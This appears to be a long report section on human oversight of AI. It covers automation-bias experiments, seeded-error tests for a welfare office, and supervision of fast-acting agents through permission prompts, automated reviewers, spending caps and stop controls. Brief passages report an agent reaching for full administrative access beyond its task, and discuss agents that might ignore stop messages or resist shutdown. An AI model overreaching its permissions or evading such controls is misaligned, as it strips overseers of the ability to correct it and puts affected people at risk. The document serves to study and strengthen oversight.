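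A trial in a US child protection agency had more encouraging results. Teams of about five social workers decided which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random set of families, they could see a score from 1 to 20 that estimated how likely the child was to enter foster care within two years. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) linked the decisions to hospital records, using a sample of 4,681. Children whose teams could see the score went to hospital with injuries 21% less often, although the agency did not investigate more families overall.

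The teams used the score without simply following it. Their notes suggest that it saved them from searching through a family's history and let them concentrate on what had changed and what the caller had reported, information the algorithm did not have. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score also did better than the algorithm would have done alone. They had to estimate this because the law did not allow them to test the algorithm without people.

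### Evidence from medicine

In a randomised trial of a language model that helps general cardiologists assess complex cases, the cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of the model's responses. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that the overseeing cardiologists usually identified them, and that cardiologist and model together made fewer errors. The 6.5% includes only fabrications that the cardiologists reported, so the true rate may be higher.

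*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the largest medical trial, which tested AI in breast cancer screening in Sweden. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI. The AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read a scan and helped them find suspicious areas. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance.

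This is strong evidence that a screening service can work better with AI, since it comes from ordinary patients rather than a laboratory exercise. The trial provides little evidence about oversight, because it changed the radiologists' information and the number of readers at the same time, and nobody planted wrong outputs to see who would notice. A hospital could achieve the same result with radiologists who catch many of the AI's errors, or with radiologists who catch few errors made by a very good AI.

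Trials that do plant errors give worse results. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes one that ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Doctors trained in AI diagnosed six cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. One group received only correct suggestions, while the other received deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The newsletter AI-Rx reports that the first group scored 84.9% and the second 73.3%. The errors lowered scores even though the doctors had been trained in AI and were free to ignore the suggestions.

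The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports the best-known figures, from a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into standard categories of suspicion with the help of what they believed was a new AI product. Its suggestions were right for the first ten scans, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of scans that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced radiologists did much better on these scans, but their share still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

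### Evidence from hiring and lending

In a University of Washington experiment, people chose three of five job candidates to interview. Four of the five were equally qualified, and names or memberships signalled their race. Participants chose once without help and then with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Their choices came to mirror the bias in the recommendations, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*.

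The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger test, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They recruited 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose between applicants in 12 pairs, either alone or with one of two AI systems. The "generic" system used gender and nationality to predict performance and favoured men and Germans. The "fair" system ignored both characteristics. The researchers told participants which system they had, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

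The warning made no visible difference. Participants were equally likely to follow the fair system and the generic one. Even when a system rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Without AI, participants tended to favour women. With the fair system, this preference disappeared, and with the generic system, they discriminated against women.

Gaudeul and colleagues describe the low rate of agreement as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, and contrast it with automation bias. Participants often overrode the systems, but no more often when the advice was discriminatory, so the overrides did little to protect applicants. In follow-up interviews, professionals said that they put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness and that they wanted clearer guidance on when to override.

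The experiment also shows that an organisation has to define errors before it can count them. The generic hiring system predicted performance correctly in 91% of cases and the fair one in 85%, and the human resources professionals earned more if the person they hired performed well. Following the generic system, although it discriminated, was therefore not an error by the measure that determined their pay.

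### What separates success from failure

The results vary too much to conclude that people in general can or cannot oversee AI. In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the people were more accurate than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was more accurate. This is a problem for oversight because organisations usually buy systems they expect to outperform their staff.

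*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) suggests why. It reanalyzes ten datasets with over 41,000 human judgments, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to detecting faked videos. When a person and an AI disagreed, people switched to the AI's answer in 34% of cases when it was right and in about 20% when it was wrong. They mostly kept their own answers, but the deeper problem was that they were poor at telling good advice from bad. Automation bias and algorithm aversion may both be symptoms of this problem. People tend to accept the AI's answer if they see it before forming a view and to keep their own if they have already decided, largely regardless of whether the AI is right.

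Overseers can tell good advice from bad when they have something to check it against. The law students could click through to the sentence the assistant had relied on in the court file, while the food-benefit caseworkers saw only a confidently worded answer. Worledge and colleagues suggest choosing tasks where people can verify an answer faster than they can produce one. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, automation bias grows as an output becomes harder to confirm independently.

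Overseers also help when they know things that the system doesn't, as the child protection teams did. A caseworker can add new evidence by phoning an applicant about a gap in their income, but rereading the form the model has read adds only a second opinion, which is probably less accurate than the model's.

Some of the worst results may come from participants with little reason to care. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the tasks and earn more by finishing quickly. The studies of experts doing their usual kind of work found much weaker bias or none. But the radiologists and the doctors in Pakistan were also experts doing familiar work, so expertise and motivation can't fully explain the results.

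### Running a seeded-error test

Because results vary so much between tasks, an office cannot assume its overseers will catch errors at the rate measured in a hospital or a court. After reviewing 41 policies mandating human oversight of government algorithms, Green argued in 2022 that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look legitimate. An agency that wants to rely on oversight should have to produce evidence beforehand that it works. In *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, published in The Parliament Magazine, researchers asked the EU to require such evidence by law. Article 14 of the Act requires effective oversight but does not specify a test for it.

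A welfare office can test its caseworkers with seeded errors, which are known wrong outputs placed among real cases. It starts with closed files in which two experienced caseworkers, working separately and without seeing the model's output, agree on the right answer. Someone copies these files, changes the names and dates, and attaches a wrong recommendation to each. Each day, the office adds two copies to the 40 real applications, and a supervisor who knows which are copies removes them before any letter goes out. After 30 working days, the caseworkers have seen 60 seeded errors.

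The copies should resemble the mistakes the model makes, so many of them should involve self-employed applicants with irregular incomes. They should include both kinds of error, because a caseworker may be good at correcting errors that hurt applicants but poor at spotting false claims. The seeded errors should also be rare, because people who see many errors may become more alert than they would be at an error rate of 8%. In the trial in Pakistan, half of the suggestions in the error group were wrong.

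Suppose the caseworkers catch 30 of the 60 seeded errors. The estimated catch rate is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 37% to 63%. The office would need about 385 seeded errors to narrow that to five points either side, which would take more than nine months at two a day. Results for individuals are even less precise. If four caseworkers share the 60 equally and one catches seven of 15, that person's true rate could be from roughly a fifth to three-quarters. The office should use such a test to judge its working arrangements, not to rank its staff.

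Very small tests also produce misleading extremes, such as a catch rate of zero when someone misses all five errors. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes a standard correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of errors caught and 1 to the total number of errors. Zero out of five then becomes 0.5 out of six, or about 8%.

An independent reviewer has to measure the false override rate by rereading the real files in which caseworkers overrode the model, because the seeded errors do not reveal it. Over the same 30 days, the office handles 1,200 real applications, and about 1,104 of the model's recommendations are right. If the reviewer finds that 55 of the overrides replaced a right recommendation with a wrong decision, the false override rate is about 5%, with an interval from 3.7% to 6.3%. The break-even point is also uncertain because it depends on the catch rate: it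 is 3.2% if caseworkers catch 37% of errors and 5.5% if they catch 63%. Because these ranges overlap, the office still could not say after six weeks whether its review removes more errors than it adds.

The test is still worth running, because sixty seeded errors are enough to expose an arrangement that barely works. If caseworkers caught only six, the true detection rate would almost certainly be below 25%, and the office could stop describing their review as a safeguard. The data also accumulate, so a year of modest testing gives a useful estimate. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues suggest measuring both how well overseers detect wrong outputs and how well they correct them, and comparing different designs. For example, the office could seed errors under a 12-minute and a two-minute limit and see how many more caseworkers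 catch with the extra time.

The office should also have caseworkers decide some files without the model, because the old process made mistakes too. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026) cites an estimate that 44% of SNAP denials are incorrect. An office whose caseworkers and model together make 860 errors does worse than the model alone, but it may still make far fewer errors than it did before it had the model.

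### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Asking people to judge a case before they see the AI's output has the best support, provided that the organisation also changes how it resolves disagreements between the person and the AI. Berger and colleagues compared ordinary AI advice with a process in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, the decision stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. This process was more accurate in all ten datasets, by an average of 4.45 percentage points, and required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

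If all three judgments are independent and each caseworker alone is right with probability p, the arrangement reaches the right answer in the welfare office with probability

0.92p + 0.08p² + 0.92p(1 − p)

The terms cover the cases where the caseworker and the model are both right, where two caseworkers outvote a wrong model, and where the second caseworker sides with a right model against the first. If caseworkers are right 85% of the time, the office would make about 430 errors a year instead of 800. A second caseworker would need to read about 2,060 files, which would take some 410 hours at 12 minutes each. If caseworkers are right only 75% of the time, the office would make about 925 errors. The arrangement makes fewer errors than the model alone only if caseworkers are right more than roughly 77% of the time, so the office needs to know how accurate its caseworkers are before adopting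 it.

The real gain would probably be smaller, because the same cases tend to be hard for both people and machines. When the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time. In cases where the AI was wrong, separate judgment was therefore about 12 points less accurate than ordinary advice. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. An office whose main aim is to catch the model's rare but grave errors could reasonably choose ordinary advice instead. Berger and colleagues also built their comparison by pairing judgments that people had already made, so their data don't show how staff would behave if they worked this way every day.

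Explanations help overseers less than their popularity suggests. Berger and colleagues found that separate judgment still did better in 11 of the 16 experimental conditions in which the AI explained its answer. Explanations added nothing to plain advice for expert dermatologists. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. In the experiment described in The Parliament Magazine, people did not learn to ignore poor advice even after several rounds with an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

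The assistant for court cases also explained its answers, and its users did well. Worledge and colleagues distinguish explanations that suggest how a system reached its answer from those that help a person verify it. "Irregular income contributed 40% to this recommendation" is the first kind, and it gives a caseworker nothing to look up. If the explanation is instead "The March statement shows a deposit of €1,900 that the form omits", the caseworker can check the statement and the form. The distinction is plausible, but their experiment compared students with and without the whole assistant, so it doesn't show how much the citations contributed.

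Training and warnings are not enough on their own. Wrong or discriminatory advice influenced the doctors in Pakistan despite their training, and the recruiters and bankers despite their warning. Training that changes people's first experience of a system may be more useful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that early interactions strongly shape how people behave later. Dratsch and colleagues used this effect when they showed radiologists ten correct suggestions in a row. An office could instead follow the EDPS's advice and show new overseers real failures during their training. The Washington researchers found that bias fell by a modest 13% when participants first took a short test of unconscious associations.

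Making it easier for overseers to disagree with the AI is probably cheaper than any of this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people who checked labels that an AI had suggested. They corrected fewer of the wrong labels when a correction took extra effort. This is another reason to avoid requiring caseworkers to file a report when they override the model but not when they accept its output.

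Rotation means moving people between oversight and other work so that their attention recovers. None of these experiments tested it, and the argument for it is that people generally find it hard to stay alert. In the food-benefit experiment, caseworkers answered faster as the 45 questions went on, which Gosciak and colleagues think may reflect fatigue, particularly near the end. Accuracy fell slightly among those who worked alone and rose slightly among those with chatbot suggestions, who also seemed less tired in the later questions. A full working week may have a stronger effect than 45 questions. The office can test for fatigue by comparing how many seeded errors its caseworkers catch in the morning and late in the afternoon.

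### Loss of skill

Oversight may also weaken the skills it depends on. Someone who mostly confirms a machine's answers gets less practice at finding their own, and a test in the first month will not reveal the loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies performed without the AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28% before its introduction to 22% afterwards.

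The study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the fall. It also does not show that patients were worse off overall, since many had examinations with the AI switched on. But the skill to work without AI matters more for an overseer than for an ordinary user. A doctor who can no longer find a growth alone will not notice when the AI misses one. Similarly, a welfare office that stops its model after a fault needs caseworkers who can still process an application by hand.

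Berger and colleagues see separate judgment as a way to protect skill, because people keep making whole decisions themselves. The education studies they cite support this view. In some, students learned less when they relied on AI. Others found benefits when people used AI only some of the time or tried to solve the problem themselves first. It is still unknown whether the same holds for experienced professionals over several years.

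The office could at least watch for a decline in caseworkers' unaided accuracy by withholding the model's output in a random 5% of files, or 500 a year, and having an independent reviewer check the results. With that many files, a fall from 85% to 80% between one year and the next would barely be distinguishable from chance, so a smaller decline would take several years to detect. Working on these files would also give caseworkers regular practice, which may be more valuable than the measurement.

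### Dignity and accountability

Defenders of oversight can reply that it has purposes besides accuracy. An applicant who loses a benefit may want a person to hear their account, give reasons and take responsibility, and a machine can do none of this even if its decision is correct. *Better together*, an article on fairness in the AI Act, treats accountability and empathy as parts of fairness alongside equal treatment. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act's concern with automation bias may reflect a choice to accept some human error so that people keep making the decisions.

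The argument is persuasive, since few people would accept a court that replaced its judges with a slightly more accurate program and left nobody responsible for the verdict. An office might keep a caseworker in a process for the same reason, even after a test showed that the model did better alone.

The dignity argument does not excuse an office from testing, though. The 60 errors a year that the caseworker adds affect particular households, which have not agreed to bear them for the sake of someone else's dignity. Laux and Ruschemeier themselves point out that when overseers overcorrect, they can harm the people whose rights are at stake. Being wrongly refused money for food is also an affront to dignity, even when a person has signed the letter.

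Not every form of human involvement makes a decision accountable. A caseworker who approves a file in 20 seconds has not heard the applicant and can't explain the result. Accountability requires someone who understood the case well enough to have decided otherwise, and a seeded-error test measures largely the same ability.

An office can often serve both aims by handling them in separate steps. One caseworker could speak to every applicant whom the model flags for investigation, explain the reason and record any new facts. A second caseworker would have to confirm any override before it took effect. The conversation gives the applicant a hearing and may produce information that the model lacked, and the confirmation reduces the number of correct recommendations that the office overrides.

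The evidence an office needs about its human oversight depends on what the oversight is for. In the seminar report by Langer and colleagues, the lawyer Anne Lauber-Rönsberg lists accountability and human autonomy among the goals that oversight can serve, but notes that the AI Act's concept is narrower and concerns risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. An office that presents its caseworkers as protection against the model's errors should be able to state their catch rate and false override rate. If it keeps them so that applicants can deal with a person, it should be able to state how many applicants spoke to one before the decision and whether that person could change it.

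## Overseeing systems that act faster than people can review

A caseworker can catch a wrong recommendation only if they have time to read the file before the letter goes out. If the welfare office replaces its model with an AI agent, they no longer have that time. Suppose the agent requests missing documents, checks incomes against the tax register, updates case records, schedules payments and writes to applicants. At 50 actions for each of the day's 40 applications, it would take 2,000 actions a day, or one every 14 seconds over eight hours. A caseworker who spent 30 seconds on each action would need almost 17 hours to review a single day's work.

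Several agents working at once are also harder to follow than one. An agent can hand parts of a task to others, called subagents, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, acknowledges that users then no longer see a single thread of actions. Suppose one subagent mistakes a monthly wage for a weekly one and passes the figure to another, which uses it to calculate a benefit payment. The second subagent's arithmetic is correct, so a person who reviews only the calculation finds nothing wrong.

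Some harms appear only across a series of actions. An agent might ask an applicant for the same bank statement four times in two weeks, each time for a plausible reason, until the applicant gives up. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a dilemma, because intervening in every action defeats the purpose of using an agent, but people who watch only overall patterns may not recognise a harm until it has happened.

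### How people supervise coding agents

Most of the published evidence comes from coding agents, which write and run software on a user's computer and often ask permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That figure alone is weak evidence of how carefully users review them, because most commands are harmless.

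Anthropic ran what amounts to a seeded-error test. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 of the testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session but only about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests, a decline often called approval fatigue.

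An automated check, in which a classifier reviews each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89.0%. The testers stopped only six that the check would have allowed, so adding a person to the automated check would have raised the catch rate to 89.6%.

Anthropic sells the product and used these results to justify making the automated check the default for many customers in August 2026. The testers were working on somebody else's project and had no stake in the outcome, which may partly explain their low catch rate. Anthropic also doesn't report the check's false override rate in this experiment, meaning the share of harmless commands it blocked. Still, the testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, so more motivated reviewers could catch three times as many and still miss most of them.

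Data from real use are consistent with the experiment. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose which approval method to use and a model graded the harm.

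People pay more attention when an agent asks them to approve a plan than when it makes an individual request. Users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval, but only 3% of individual requests. A rejected plan doesn't necessarily mean that the user spotted a danger, since they may have preferred another approach. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) suggests a reason for the difference. In about 400,000 sessions, people made around 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each instruction set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. A plan gives people something they know how to judge. A caseworker can tell whether it makes sense to send reminders to 300 applicants, but probably can't tell whether a database command will select the right 300.

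People supervise AI agents differently as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work an agent does between two messages from the user), compared with 5% for new users.

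Anthropic interprets this as users changing their method, from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary. That is plausible, but the interruptions seem to have had little to do with safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). The interruption rate measures how often users steer the agent, and nobody knows how many harmful actions they catch this way. People who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up after ten.

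People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Some customers may review the results later, where Anthropic can't see it. But if the pattern is real, people are least involved in the agent work that is hardest to check.

### Whether Article 14 fits agents

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, assumes a kind of control that people can rarely establish over agents. Its list of abilities assumes that overseers can understand a system's behaviour as it happens and halt or reverse its actions. But agents act too fast for people to follow, often interact with other agents, and reach decisions in ways that people understand poorly.

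The usual emergency measures can also fail. A kill switch that shuts a system down after certain events works only if someone has foreseen those events, and agents often meet situations nobody foresaw. A rollback returns a system to an earlier safe state, but there may be no such state once an agent has sent money or published a document.

Gardhouse and colleagues also criticise how the Act divides the work of oversight. The provider must design oversight measures, but they find no clear duty on the deployer to implement complex ones, although the deployer is closest to what the agent does. The provider may also know too little about the underlying model, because the Act doesn't require the model's developer to disclose enough detail. Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, so it doesn't apply to many agents. It would cover an agent that helps decide who gets a welfare benefit, but normally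 not one that writes software for the welfare office.

The argument is strongest on reading an agent's behaviour in real time, where the evidence from coding agents supports it. It is less convincing on stopping an agent, because a supervisor who sees something strange can, for example, cut off the agent's access to a payment system even if nobody predicted that particular fault. The difficulty is noticing in time, which again depends on reading the agent's behaviour.

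Oversight is limited when actions can't be reversed, but this applies to fewer actions than the argument might suggest. In Anthropic's usage data, only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, 16 of the welfare agent's 2,000 daily actions would be irreversible. The true number would be higher, because each of the 40 applications it handles a day ends with at least one letter. A person couldn't review all 2,000 actions but could still read 40 letters a day. Article 14 also requires the abilities it lists only "as appropriate and proportionate", which seems to leave room for oversight that concentrates on those letters.

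### Setting limits before the run

Baum and colleagues agree that watching agents and reacting to what they do is not enough, and they develop anticipatory oversight into a fuller method. In their method, a person sets limits in advance, including rules, values, and the conditions under which the agent must stop and hand over control (escalation conditions). After each run, the person reads the logs and the agent's stated reasons before revising the limits.

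One example is the head of a research group whose agent sorts her email, answers routine messages, schedules meetings and declines unimportant requests, dozens of times an hour. If she had to approve every reply, she might as well write them herself. But she could not learn from monthly totals whether the agent respects commitments that matter to her, such as keeping unpublished work confidential. She can instead state those commitments in advance and require the agent to refer certain messages to her.

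The rules have to be more explicit for an agent than for a human assistant. A manager who delegates work to an employee relies on shared training and unwritten customs, and can ask whether the employee understands why something matters. Baum and colleagues argue that a manager cannot reliably do any of this with an agent. In the welfare office, the agent will send reminders to an applicant who is in hospital unless someone has written a rule against it, even if all the caseworkers know not to.

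This arrangement can fail in several ways. The office might forget the rule about hospitals, or set it up so that it covers only some hospital letters. The agent might break a rule that the office stated correctly, or staff might never read the logs that show the reminders going out. Baum and colleagues want organisations to distinguish these failures because different people are responsible for them. They also hold that whoever sets the limits must answer for the result, even if they were not at fault, because they had the chance to take precautions. If a manager chose a limit, the office would then find it harder to blame the caseworker who clicked "approve".

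The proposal's main weakness, which Gardhouse and colleagues also identify in kill switches, is that an escalation condition works only if someone has thought of it beforehand. Revising the limits after each run helps with mistakes that are tolerable once, such as an unnecessary reminder, but it doesn't help the first household that loses its home because the agent stopped a payment in a situation nobody had imagined. Baum and colleagues present advance limits as an addition to live intervention. Their argument is philosophical and doesn't show how well real organisations would write the limits or read the logs. It seems reasonable to rely on advance limits for actions that staff can undo, and to have a person review the others first.

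### Deciding what a person must approve

An office that wants people to approve important actions has to decide which actions are important. Suppose a caseworker has 96 minutes a day for approvals. The table shows how much time each approval would get under three rules.

| What the caseworker must approve | Requests a day | Time for each |
|---|---|---|
| Every action | 2,000 | 3 seconds |
| Every action outside a restricted workspace | 144 | 40 seconds |
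| Every letter that opens an investigation | 8 | 12 minutes |

The middle row uses a ratio from OpenAI's coding agent, which works inside a sandbox, a restricted workspace where it can read files and run certain commands freely. It needs approval for anything beyond that. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, of which 720 went outside the sandbox. Applying that 7.2% to the welfare agent's 2,000 actions gives 144. The last row is calculated from the 2,000 "investigate" recommendations a year in the earlier example.

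Even with forty seconds per request, the caseworker would pass the fiftieth request about a third of the way through the list. If caseworkers did as well as Anthropic's testers, who caught 17% of dangerous actions in the first 50 requests and 5% after that, they would catch about 9% of dangerous actions spread evenly through the list. With eight requests a day, they would stay well short of the point where the testers' attention dropped sharply, and they would have time to open the documents.

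The office can keep the approval list short by sorting actions according to whether staff can undo them and how much harm they do if they are wrong. Correcting a spelling mistake in a case record is easy to undo and does little harm if wrong, so the agent can do it alone. Staff can't recall an acknowledgement letter, but an unnecessary one does little harm. Staff can restore an applicant's old bank details after a wrong change, but the next payment may already have gone to a stranger, so these changes belong on the approval list with the investigation letters. The office would then have slightly more than eight approval requests a day.

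A delay can give people time to review an agent's actions and stop them. If the agent's routine letters wait in a queue until four o'clock, staff can withdraw any of them before then, and a supervisor can check the queue for anything odd, such as 30 identical refusals.

Limits on an agent's permissions and spending work even when nobody is reviewing its actions. An agent that only needs to read a tax register should not be able to change it. Without such limits, agents may try to use more access than a task requires. Anthropic describes a case in which an employee asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control. An automated check caught the mismatch.

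A spending cap limits the damage from a fault that nobody foresaw. The office clears 32 applications on an average day, and if the average payment is €800, it pays out about €25,600. If it caps the agent's payments at €30,000 a day and a fault makes the agent pay everyone ten times too much, the cap blocks the fourth payment. A limit of €2,000 per payment would block the first.

These limits protect the office's money, but applicants also need limits that protect them. The agent might have to hand a case to a person after two requests for the same document, or when an application has waited ten days. Either rule would have helped the applicant who gave up after four requests for a bank statement, without anyone having to notice the pattern.

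The office could use an automated reviewer for actions that an agent may not take freely but that don't require a person's approval. OpenAI's reviewer is a separate agent that receives only the coding agent's requests to leave the sandbox. In the snapshot, it approved 713 of 720 requests and refused seven. The coding agent found a safer way to continue in four of the refused cases and asked the user in the other three, so a person received three requests instead of 720.

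A low number of interruptions doesn't prove that the reviewer is safe, though, because a reviewer that approved everything would cause none. In OpenAI's tests with constructed examples, the reviewer refused about 90% of cases where an agent overreached, for example by weakening security settings or doing something irreversible. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating the reviewer as a guarantee. An office that used one would have to test it with seeded errors, as it does with its caseworkers, and measure how often it blocks legitimate actions. Its staff would also have to decide in advance what the reviewer should refuse.

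The office still needs the analyst who compares totals to detect harms that build up over many cases. Gaube and colleagues describe such work as covering days or weeks of data. If an agent handles 200 applications in a working week, the analyst should probably check the totals daily at first, and less often once they have been stable for some time.

### Stopping an agent mid-task

When the office stops a model that only makes recommendations, caseworkers can take over the files, but an agent may be partway through a task. Suppose it corrects a payment by cancelling the old order and then creating a new one. If a supervisor stops it between the two steps, the household gets nothing. The office can avoid this by having the agent prepare the new order before it cancels the old one, or by making the payment system accept both changes or neither.

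The stop should also work without the agent's cooperation. A supervisor who can only type "stop" into a chat window depends on the agent to read and obey the message. Withdrawing the agent's access to the payment system, the case records and the outgoing post is safer, because it ends the agent's influence even if it ignores the message. The same control has to cover subagents, or they may carry on with work that the main agent gave them. The office can test this by stopping the agent during normal work and measuring how many applications are left half-finished and how long staff take to take them over.

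Staff can take over only if they can tell what the agent has done. A log of 2,000 actions a day contains that information, but nobody will read it. A more useful record has a short entry for each application, listing the documents the agent used, the letters and payments it sent, the rule that allowed each one, and the steps that remain. The full log is still needed because the agent's summary may be wrong, and an auditor will want to compare the two.

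Developers can also try to build acceptance of shutdown into the models themselves. On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its in-house models. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division, called it a constitution of sorts for the company's future models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). Gibson (2026) reports in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* that the draft bars the models from resisting correction, modification or complete shutdown by authorised people. This is one of several red lines that neither users nor the businesses running the models can override.

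Other parts of the draft concern agents more directly. A model must stay within the task its operator has set, keep its reasoning visible, and not expand its own goals or conceal its actions. Any subagents it uses must follow safety limits at least as strict as its own and obey instructions to shut down. Microsoft opened the draft to six weeks of public comment and intends to use a revised version to guide model development from 2027.

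The rule on subagents is valuable because it covers a gap a deployer could easily overlook. But the code describes how Microsoft wants its models to behave, and a model trained to follow it might still fail to. Only tests on the finished models can show how often they stop when told to, including in the middle of a long task. For the welfare office, a model that accepts shutdown would be a backup to the power to withdraw its access. "Authorised people" can stop an agent only if one of them is on duty while it runs, and the code leaves that to the organisation using the model. An office that lets its agent work overnight therefore needs someone on duty with the authority to stop it, or an agent that cannot send letters or payments until morning.

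## Carrying out an ethical review that can change the decision

Approval lists, spending caps and trained overseers limit the harm a system does once an organisation is using it. An ethical review has to come earlier, while the organisation can still decide against the system. If the welfare office reviews its model after signing a three-year contract and moving half its caseworkers to other jobs, the reviewers can hardly reject it, whatever they find.

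### From purpose to decision

The office begins by writing down a purpose that the system could fail to achieve, such as "wrongly investigating fewer applicants than caseworkers do today, without paying more false claims". "Modernising benefit checks" would be too vague. The office can claim success on the first purpose only if it has measured how its caseworkers perform without the model. That measurement also describes the most obvious alternative, carrying on without AI. The office might also consider checking applications at random, or rewriting a question about income that self-employed applicants keep misreading.

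The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, included this comparison in a draft template for assessments under the GDPR. The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026) has a field for evidence that the plan is effective and is the least intrusive option, and another to weigh its benefits against its effects on people's rights. A plan can pass the first test but fail the second if, for example, even the least intrusive way to catch a handful of false claims is out of proportion to the money at stake.

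Sometimes a different purpose would serve people better. When self-employed people apply for a benefit in Amsterdam, a system compares their answers with other records and grants the benefit automatically if everything matches. About 5% of applications go through without an employee's involvement, according to the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register. If the system wrongly grants a benefit, the city loses money, but no household waits for a payment because a model flagged it as suspicious.

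The office then lists who may be harmed and how. The EDPB's template separates harm that occurs when a system works as planned from harm caused by malfunctions, leaks and attacks. The first kind is easier to overlook, and it includes harm from errors the office expects. The office knows that 8% of the model's recommendations will be wrong, so the harm to an applicant who waits weeks after a wrong "investigate" recommendation is of this kind. The list should include people who never applied, such as a partner whose bank statements an investigator will read. It should also include people who belong to more than one group, such as self-employed parents, whose problems may not show in the averages for self-employed people or for parents.

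Managers can't reliably guess what applicants would say about the system. In a study of attitudes to AI in welfare, people who did not receive benefits overestimated how much recipients trusted it, even when offered a reward for guessing correctly. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports that a hypothetical right of appeal raised recipients' trust only slightly. The office should therefore ask applicants and their advocates whether to use the model before asking how it should work. It should also answer each objection in writing so that people can tell what the consultation changed.

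Testing for unequal errors requires information that offices often avoid holding. An office that doesn't know its applicants' ethnic origin can't check directly whether its model wrongly flags one group more often. According to the text kept by the Future of Life Institute, the amended AI Act now allows, but doesn't require, deployers of high-risk systems to use such sensitive data to find and correct bias. They may use it only if it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must not pass the data on, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias.

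Before the results come in, the reviewers should choose the measure of fairness and the largest difference between groups they will accept. Otherwise the project team can search for a measure on which the model looks good. Suppose the model wrongly flags 5% of all applicants but 12% of the self-employed, who make up a tenth of the total. The reviewers could refuse the model, or they could approve a six-month trial on condition that caseworkers handle self-employed applications without the model. This condition would remove 120 of the model's 500 wrong "investigate" recommendations a year. Caseworkers would need about 200 hours a year to handle these applications, at 12 minutes a file, and would make some errors of their own.

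Whoever decides should not depend on the project's success. The office could give the decision to a reviewer outside the department that wants the model, and allow only the head of the office to overrule a refusal, with written reasons. A condition of approval such as "monitor for bias" will achieve little unless the decision names who will do it, sets a date, and requires the office to switch the model off if the figures do not arrive.

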